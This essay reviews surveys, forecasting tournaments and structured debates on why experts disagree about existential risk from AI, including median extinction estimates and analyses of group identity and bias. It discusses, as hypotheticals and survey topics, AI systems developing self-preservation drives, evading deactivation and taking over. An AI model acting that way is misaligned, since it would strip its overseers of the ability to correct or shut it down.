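Several teams have surveyed AI researchers, and others have analysed what they say on podcasts and whom they write papers with. This evidence can show whether camps exist and what their members have in common, but not whether belonging to a camp changes anyone's estimate, because researchers choose their own camps. Nobody appears to have followed AI researchers as they changed employers.

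### Two clusters of belief

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded (about 10%) rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field looked for statements whose ratings were correlated. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to say technical researchers should worry about catastrophe, an outlook Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

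Field grouped statements rather than people, and picked the five statements in the two clusters because their correlations were strongest. These correlations do not prove that there are two kinds of expert, since answers can correlate even when people's views differ only by degree. Some answers also cut across the clusters. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

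The averages by occupation show who disagreed most. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
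| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers answered differently. Yet the three groups barely differed on self-preservation drives, the belief that is supposed to define the "agent" outlook. Safety researchers were much more likely to think existing methods could lead to AGI, so some of their extra concern may come from expecting more powerful systems.

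The figures for safety researchers come from very few people. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be ten people out of 111. But the percentages for the four occupational groups (66.3, 16.3, 9.3 and 8.1) exactly fit a total of 86 people, including eight safety researchers. Every average Field reports for safety researchers is also a whole number of sevenths, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's survey. People from one programme may agree because they applied with the same worries, read the same texts there or became friends, and the survey data can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

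Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, grouped about 2,200 AI scientists in the United States by how likely they thought AI was to bring certain benefits, such as better health, and certain harms, such as worse inequality, threats to personal liberty and job losses. The largest group, 41%, expected a lot of both. Another 23% expected mainly benefits, 21% expected mainly harms, and the remaining 15% had weaker opinions. Most of the scientists belonged to neither of the two one-sided groups, which look something like camps.

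More conservative scientists saw less risk and more benefit in AI, as did those who agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public. Scientists who followed political news closely saw more risk. These links were modest, and all the characteristics in Bao's equation together accounted for about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. In the 2012 survey of the American public, cultural worldview alone accounted for 31% of the variation in concern about climate change, though the topic and the measure of values were different.

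Bao's results for AI scientists are the closest equivalent to the public surveys on worldviews, and like those surveys, they cannot separate group loyalty from honest prior beliefs. Bao also did not ask about human extinction, the question on which the AI risk camps differ most, so the results don't show whether politics divides scientists on it.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This is Field's most quoted figure, but it counts only respondents who said they knew a fair amount about the idea or knew it well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the idea,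 and the true share is higher, because the 63% includes an unreported number who had heard of it.

Respondents who knew the safety concepts worried more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about a quarter of the sample was familiar with the concept, so the 15% is three or four people. Field's safety researchers knew these concepts better than the other respondents and could make up a quarter to a third of the familiar group. Field does not report whether familiarity was linked to concern among the academics alone.

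Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. On this account, an engineer who has never encountered the argument for instrumental convergence would worry more if someone explained it to her. But Field would have found the same result if people who were already worried went into safety research and learned its vocabulary there, or if people who joined a group of safety researchers adopted its vocabulary and judgements to win its respect.

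Part of the survey could have helped to separate these explanations. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: three warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. When respondents rated the statements again, concern had risen slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If lack of knowledge were the main cause of scepticism, we would expect a good explanation to make more difference. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and reading took less than five minutes. Field thinks some people may have been defensive. Others may have already known the arguments and taken them into account, in which case an honest reader would not change their ratings.

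The most concerned respondents, however, knew slightly less than the others about empirical machine learning, including technical topics such as Markov random fields. A sceptic could use this to argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. Each side can point to a gap in the other's knowledge, and which gap matters depends on what one thinks an expert on AI risk needs to know.

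### Asking about extinction

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents out of about 20,000 invited. In one question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

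*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much risk estimates depend on who answers. Before an event at Harvard University, the audience answered almost the same question as the researchers had, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. They had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and more than two years of rapid AI progress had passed since the researchers' survey.

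Critics objected to the questions in the AI Impacts survey and to the organisation's funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought that many were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival.

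In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She adds that the median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

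This is good evidence that activists did not produce the median. It also suggests that ordinary researchers can give alarming-sounding figures without belonging to a camp. But it does not answer Dietterich's objection. Someone who has barely thought about a question may say 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", which gives a risk modeller little to work with.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities, and sorted the 3,718 answers into topics. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%. A separate category for AI alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems pursue what humans want and remain under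 human control, received 4.0%.

How small the worried group looks depends on which answers are counted. Adding the answers about advanced AI, general safety fears and human disempowerment to these two categories would bring the total to at most 12%, since some answers received more than one label. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The researchers' description of their method gives no measure of how often two people sorted the same answer the same way.

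The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% probability and still name misinformation as her greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues' result shows that existential risk is not a leading concern for most AI researchers, but not that they think the risk is negligible. The researchers' answers also predate the AI progress of the past two years.

The two teams have criticised each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty, and they describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk. Grace objects that O'Donovan and colleagues' results include only 4% of the people they invited, compared with 15% for AI Impacts, and that they excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They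 analysed 4,260 responses to 99,516 invitations, which is about 4%, as Grace says.

Each team obtained a result that suits its outlook. AI Impacts found that researchers take extinction seriously, and O'Donovan and colleagues, who consider concern about extinction speculative, found that few researchers put it first. Both results can be explained without dishonesty. Like the teams that analysed the immigration data, each made defensible choices, and here the choice of question largely determined what the answers could show.

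*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers. Nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227 whose type of employer is known, nine worked at a company developing the most advanced AI. Requiring experience in AI risk is reasonable, but it keeps out many of the sceptics a balanced panel would need, because someone who thinks the risk is imaginary is unlikely to have spent two years working on it.

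### Where the arguments diverge

Surveys record conclusions but rarely the reasons for them. Koçak and colleagues looked for the reasons in 493 episodes, released between 2018 and March 2026, of the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, values and definitions.

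The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and had the models find where the two lines of reasoning first conflicted. To judge whether a type of premise caused more than its share of disagreement, they compared how often the sides clashed over it with how often it appeared in the arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
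|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Nearly a fifth of the disagreements were over current facts, about half as many as the number of factual premises would suggest. About two-thirds were over causes or forecasts.

The exchange that the researchers constructed between LeCun and Yampolskiy illustrates such disagreements. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop defences along the way, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to protect people from harmful ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century, and adds that a failure could leave nobody to try again. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether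 people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues contrast this pattern with explanations of public disagreement based on worldviews and moral values, which they think would not predict it. But Kahan's account predicts something similar. In the climate debate, people with different loyalties usually argue about whether humans are warming the planet and what will happen if they are, rather than about the value of industry. If loyalty affects how people weigh evidence, it will affect their beliefs about causes and their forecasts. It can also influence forecasts more easily than beliefs about facts that anyone can look up. The podcast study is therefore good evidence that experts frame their disagreement as one about how the world works, but little evidence about why they hold these beliefs.

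The data have other limits. One host chose the guests. Many of them argue about AI in public, which may make them more prone to motivated reasoning than other researchers, if Little and Nunnari's results on arguing for a side apply to them. Most of the people compared had never spoken to one another and might have found more common ground if they had. The researchers also note that stated reasons need not match the private reasoning that led to an opinion. Even so, a months-long structured debate that gave opposing experts ample chance to bring out hidden value differences also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models.

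### Who works with whom

Researchers need the good opinion of their co-authors, who may later write them references or review their grant applications. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used co-authorship to measure how separate two communities that both warn about AI are. It describes safety researchers as concentrating on the control of advanced systems, and ethics researchers on present harms such as discrimination. Some ethicists see talk of extinction as a distraction, while some safety researchers find the ethicists' demands for justice too vague to build into a system.

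Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used the keywords in each author's papers to classify the author as purely safety, purely ethics or mixed, and then examined the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

The 83.1% figure seems to leave out the 51% of authors who were classed as mixed. It can be reproduced exactly from the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if one counts only collaborations between authors who published on only one side. The division among these authors is sharp, since we would expect about half of the collaborations between them to stay within a community if they ignored the boundary. It is less sharp in the field as a whole, although an author needed only an occasional keyword from the other side to count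 as mixed.

Differences in training could produce much of this separation, even if neither side dislikes the other's field. A researcher studying how a model represents information internally needs a co-author who knows the mathematics, while one studying discrimination in hiring may need a sociologist. The network does show that many specialists on each side depend professionally on people who share their priorities. Identity-protective cognition could develop under these conditions, but the network does not show that it has.

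### Public statements and private beliefs

Camps can also split. In 2025, while promoting a public statement against building superintelligence, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the AI safety community had divided in two. One group thinks superintelligence is inevitable and that its own company or country should therefore build it first, as safely as possible. The other thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark asked people which side they were on and said he wanted the public to understand a real difference in policy.

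Several people in the same community objected to being asked. One worried that naming the groups would make them more real. Another approved of pointing out a major disagreement but said that asking people to pick a side encouraged them to think as members of that side instead of examining a particular belief. A third complained that the division left out his own position, which was to seek global coordination while preparing for a world without it. One supporter of the division said people should stop treating the first camp's position as just a view, and compared it with the work of statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer.

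This exchange is better evidence of a forming group identity than correlated survey answers are, because some people were sorting themselves and their colleagues into sides and others were resisting. It also suggests that asking experts to name their camp before they give an estimate may prompt them to answer as members of it. Kahan and colleagues left the worldview questions until the end of their experiment with judges for a similar reason.

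Signatures on public statements don't reliably show who belongs to which camp. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. Tegmark says he invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. They may have become less worried, but the 2025 statement also asked for a prohibition, which someone could oppose without thinking AI safe. One OpenAI researcher refused to sign because he thought the wording was vague and a ban would drive development into secrecy. Another person, who had signed in 2023, liked the first part of the new statement but disliked the part that seemed to leave the decision to a popular vote.

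People can also sign the same statement for opposite reasons. If a statement accuses an AI company of recklessness, a safety researcher might sign it because she fears what the company is building, while someone who wants faster AI development might sign it because he resents the company's warnings and thinks they are hypocritical. The signers may therefore include people who don't think AI risk is high.

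Some people who hold the relevant belief do not sign. Tegmark reported that a researcher at one of the top AI companies would have signed the 2025 statement but feared the professional effects. The OpenAI researcher who objected to the wording disputed that this was a general problem. He did not expect colleagues to suffer for signing, and said he knew of nobody who had faced pressure for supporting an earlier proposal for a Californian AI safety law. Both could be right, since companies and managers differ, and someone who faced pressure might not tell a colleague who disagreed with her.

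Even if Tegmark's account is accurate, it does not describe identity-protective cognition. The researcher had apparently weighed the evidence and reached a conclusion that was awkward for his employer, which he then hid. An identity-protective reasoner would have avoided reaching that conclusion. An anonymous survey can reveal a hidden belief, but it cannot correct one that loyalty has shaped. Hiding a belief may also lead to identity-protective cognition, since someone who publicly defends a company's position for years may eventually come to believe it.

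### Accusations of bias in both directions

Members of each camp accuse the others of believing what suits them. Critics say that those who build AI play down its dangers because they profit from it and want to avoid regulation. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that companies could use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool, much as tobacco companies had used doubts about the harm of smoking. He thought most of the scepticism at the time was honest.

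Surveys offer limited support for this charge. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk as their main worry was about the same in companies and universities. AI Impacts also found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers. These surveys group together everyone who works in a company, though a bank's data scientist has much less at stake than an engineer at a company that is trying to build AGI.

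The charge of self-interest is also hard to apply to the company leaders who signed the 2023 statement, since companies do not normally warn that their products might end humanity. Some critics think that such warnings are self-serving too. In Scientific American, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven describes vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. That may be so, but if both reassurance and alarm count as signs of self-interest, nothing a company leader says could count against the charge.

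Critics charge that safety researchers' jobs, grants and reputations depend on the danger being real. Grace answers that money for surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. That may well be true, but funders could influence the field without anyone trying to please them. If they mainly support people who already find the danger plausible, the field will fill up with such people, and each can truthfully say that no funder asked for a particular result. This selection would make the field lopsided without biasing any member's reasoning.

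Grace also mentions having written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. Such work tells us more about how someone reasons than who funds them does, because it goes against what colleagues might like to hear. The same is true when a company engineer warns about the system she is building. Neither proves a lack of bias, and people who make such statements may differ from those who stay silent. But we would expect few such statements if loyalty to a camp decided what its members say.

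## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates on AI risk

Forecasting tournaments and structured debates bring opponents together for weeks or months and record their estimates before and after, so researchers can see whether argument changes anyone's estimate. Surveys and podcasts record opinions at only one moment. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works with the economist Ezra Karger and others, has organised both tournaments and debates on AI risk. It mostly compares specialists with superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments.

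### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates rest on forecasts people rarely state, and that the organisers wanted to make them explicit.

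Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, partly in teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Good explanations can be rewarded without that wait.

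| By 2100, because of AI | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and pathogens, but the difference was largest for AI. Months of discussion hardly changed either side's view.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, rather than weighing evidence about the distant future as Bayesians would. They think people do this more freely when a mistake is unlikely to be exposed and embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and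 overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk would be.

Both findings fit a bias that feedback normally restrains, but they also have innocent explanations. The camps disagree about what will happen once AI is very powerful, and short-term questions have little to do with that. People who find an argument convincing also tend to expect it to convince others, whether or not their friends all agree. And people can look for confirming evidence without any group being involved.

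The choice of experts may also have affected the gap. The organisers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asking readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Readers of that forum are more likely than most specialists to worry about AI, although the notice does not show how many took part.

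### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks for competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

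| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The combined ratio is much smaller than the 65 or so that multiplying the four would give, because the outcomes are far from independent. All four depended on how fast AI models in general improved. Still, someone who considered the two groups equally well informed about the pace of AI in 2022 should now consider the experts better informed.

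Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The accuracy results therefore do not settle whose estimate of extinction risk was better.

That comparison is a weak test, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Some were about carbon capture or the price of hydrogen, where both groups expected too much progress. Always predicting no change did as well as the individual forecasters, so a person could score well by habitually expecting little to happen. That habit helps on most questions but hurts on AI benchmarks. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that one side's estimates come from people who are bad at forecasting in general.

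More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and others, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round that asked whether AI will speed up its own development, which some experts expect to cause an explosion of capabilities. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first round to repeat a question from the panel's opening round in summer 2025.

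Asking panellists the same questions repeatedly shows how much each of them changes their estimates after the same news. It would be a better test for bias if they had also said beforehand how likely they thought the news was, as Tetlock's political experts did.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Critics of the tournament suspected its participants had not really engaged with one another. Some thought the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their outlook. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up meant to address both complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

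The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the project's researchers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

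The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Each participant had a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

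The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

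The concerned group's median estimate fell from odds of 1:3 to 1:4 over the two months, equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. The sceptics' median rose by the equivalent of a ratio of 1.2. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 200 times as high at the end. By then, however, the estimates of the least worried concerned participant and the most worried sceptic were less than half a percentage point apart.

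Even this movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates, one more corrected a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

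### Understanding without agreement

After the eight weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave very similar lists, so their remaining disagreement probably did not come from ignorance of each other's arguments. Both said that the case for low risk rests on how hard it is to kill everyone, how many things would have to go wrong, and the lack of real examples to support the theory, while the case for high risk rests on rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives to be careless. One sceptic, whom the researchers called Blake, wrote his summary of the concerned side's case in that side's voice, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

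The result is fairly strong evidence against the deficit account, at least in its simple form, because the participants were capable people who had read the opposing case and could repeat it accurately. However, summarising an argument does not prove that someone appreciates its strength, and a few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

The sceptics may already have allowed for most of what they heard, since they had spent part of the previous year in a tournament on the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a similar pattern in a Harvard audience that heard a talk by Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably destroy humanity, and then a moderated conversation with him. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs.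 Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight did not change their estimates and two lowered them. Soares co-wrote the paper, and newcomers may have felt some pressure to agree with him, so the event is better evidence that experts mostly kept their estimates than that newcomers learned something.

Structured disagreement also fails to change some people's minds in fields other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars in adversarial collaborations were asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those projects usually collected new data, whereas the AI participants mainly had each other's opinions to consider.

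### Measuring a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely it was to happen by 2030 and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the question's value of information, meaning how far its answer should move a person on average:

**value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)**

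Here D is the distance between a person's old estimate p and the new estimate q that she would hold after that answer:

**D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))**

In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will show they can copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if they do and fall to 15.7% if they don't. With logarithms to base 10, the distances from her current estimate to these two are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information, which is their probability-weighted average, is about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her. The question is therefore worth about 2% of that maximum, which was typical of the better cruxes for the concerned group.

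The same logic explains why the sceptics expected to move so little. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher, because the average of her possible future estimates would then exceed her present one. Some of the sceptics' apparent stubbornness therefore comes from starting near zero.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair in the middle of their ranking, Blake at 0.2% and a concerned participant, Yael, at 22.9%. After a positive finding, Blake's forecast would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%. After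 a negative one, they would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%. The pair's combined forecasts put the probability of a positive finding at about 22%, which makes the expected gap between them 21.7 percentage points, about one point less than the present gap. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the disagreement would shrink by 5.35%.

Yael and Blake are expected to converge because the evaluators might find nothing, which would reassure Yael. A positive finding would worry them both more but push their estimates further apart. The wider group of sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. A positive finding would raise their median estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

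These conditional forecasts are unreliable, and people may not know in advance what will change their minds. The researchers asked twice about a scenario in which AI systems kill people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. When participants had ten minutes, the median concerned participant said such incidents would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When they had an hour, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them had lowered theirs because of policy news.

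### Whose change of mind matters

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. Another was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from 0.4%. The table shows how much the median participant would learn from each answer, as a share of the most he or she could learn.

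| Change of mind by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |

If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would cut their own from about 25% to 6%. Of the nine sceptics who answered, seven would not change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, explained that the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me". This question would also increase disagreement between the groups the most, because the alignment researchers would probably not halve their estimates by 2030, and the concerned participants would then become more worried while the sceptics ignored the result.

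This finding resembles identity-protective cognition more than any other in the project. Each group gives most weight to its own authorities, much as the public did in Kahan and colleagues' experiment on choosing experts. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish two ways peers might influence people's views. People may defer to their peers because of social pressure, or they may infer that surprising evidence has appeared when people whose reasoning they trust change their minds. The researchers consider the second explanation more likely but did not test it.

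Their reading is plausible. If several leading alignment researchers became much less worried, someone would probably have made real progress on alignment, which would explain why the concerned participants would cut their own estimates by more than half. The sceptics also have good reason to trust superforecasters, who earned the title by being accurate. And the table is less symmetrical than it looks, because a twelvefold rise in the superforecasters' estimate would be far more surprising than a halving of the researchers'. That may explain why the concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters while the sceptics would give none to alignment researchers.

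But trust can itself come from loyalty, as with the news outlets people followed in the pandemic. Asking the question in two versions could help separate the influence of information from that of social pressure. In one version, the alignment researchers announce their change of mind publicly, and in the other they reveal it only in an anonymous survey. The evidence is about equally good in both, or slightly better in the survey, where nobody has an audience to please. Social pressure should operate mainly in the public version, because a public announcement makes it safe for colleagues to say the same. If the public version moved participants much more, information alone would not explain the difference well.

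### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. The concerned participants' picture of AI resembles the "uncontrollable agent" cluster in Field's survey.

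A concerned participant called Teshi said that, as a result, sceptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people list what must go right for it to survive. If four things must go wrong, each with a probability of 20%, the risk is 0.16%. If three things must go right, each with a probability of 90%, the chance of success is about 73% and the risk is 27%. These figures are invented, but they are close to the two groups' medians, and neither calculation involves misreading evidence. The two sides disagree about which list describes the situation.

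Such habits could reasonably come from the work each group does. Superforecasters practise on questions about geopolitics that typically resolve within two years, where expecting slow change works well. Researchers who study how AI systems might pursue goals have to work from theory, because the systems they worry about do not exist yet. But a habit can also mark group membership, and forecasters who prize base rates may think less of a colleague who abandons them. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why the groups reason differently, and mention knowledge, training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. They also note that the lack of convergence raises the question of how much non-epistemic factors drive beliefs about AI risk, and cite the literature on motivated reasoning.

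The groups agreed on more than their headline figures show. Both thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human wellbeing.

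| When a bad outcome would occur | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows are medians of separate answers, so they do not add up exactly. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the agreement to both the longer horizon and the wider range of outcomes. The wider range seems to account for much of it. Before 2100, the concerned estimate is about five times the sceptical one for the wider range of outcomes, compared with about 200 times for existential catastrophe. The longer horizon closes most of the remaining gap. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the sceptics answered "never".

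The sceptics gave a 30% chance of disaster by the year 3000. A camp that protected its identity by denying that AI is dangerous would be unlikely to give such a high estimate. Many of the sceptics did not regard themselves as unconcerned. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should call for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The researchers used "sceptic" as a label for people with low estimates, who may not recognise one another as members of a camp. On the other hand, an estimate about the year 3000 does not threaten anyone's friendships today. If a group's standing depends on any claim, it is more likely the one about this century, on which the two sides remained far apart.

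### Who the participants were

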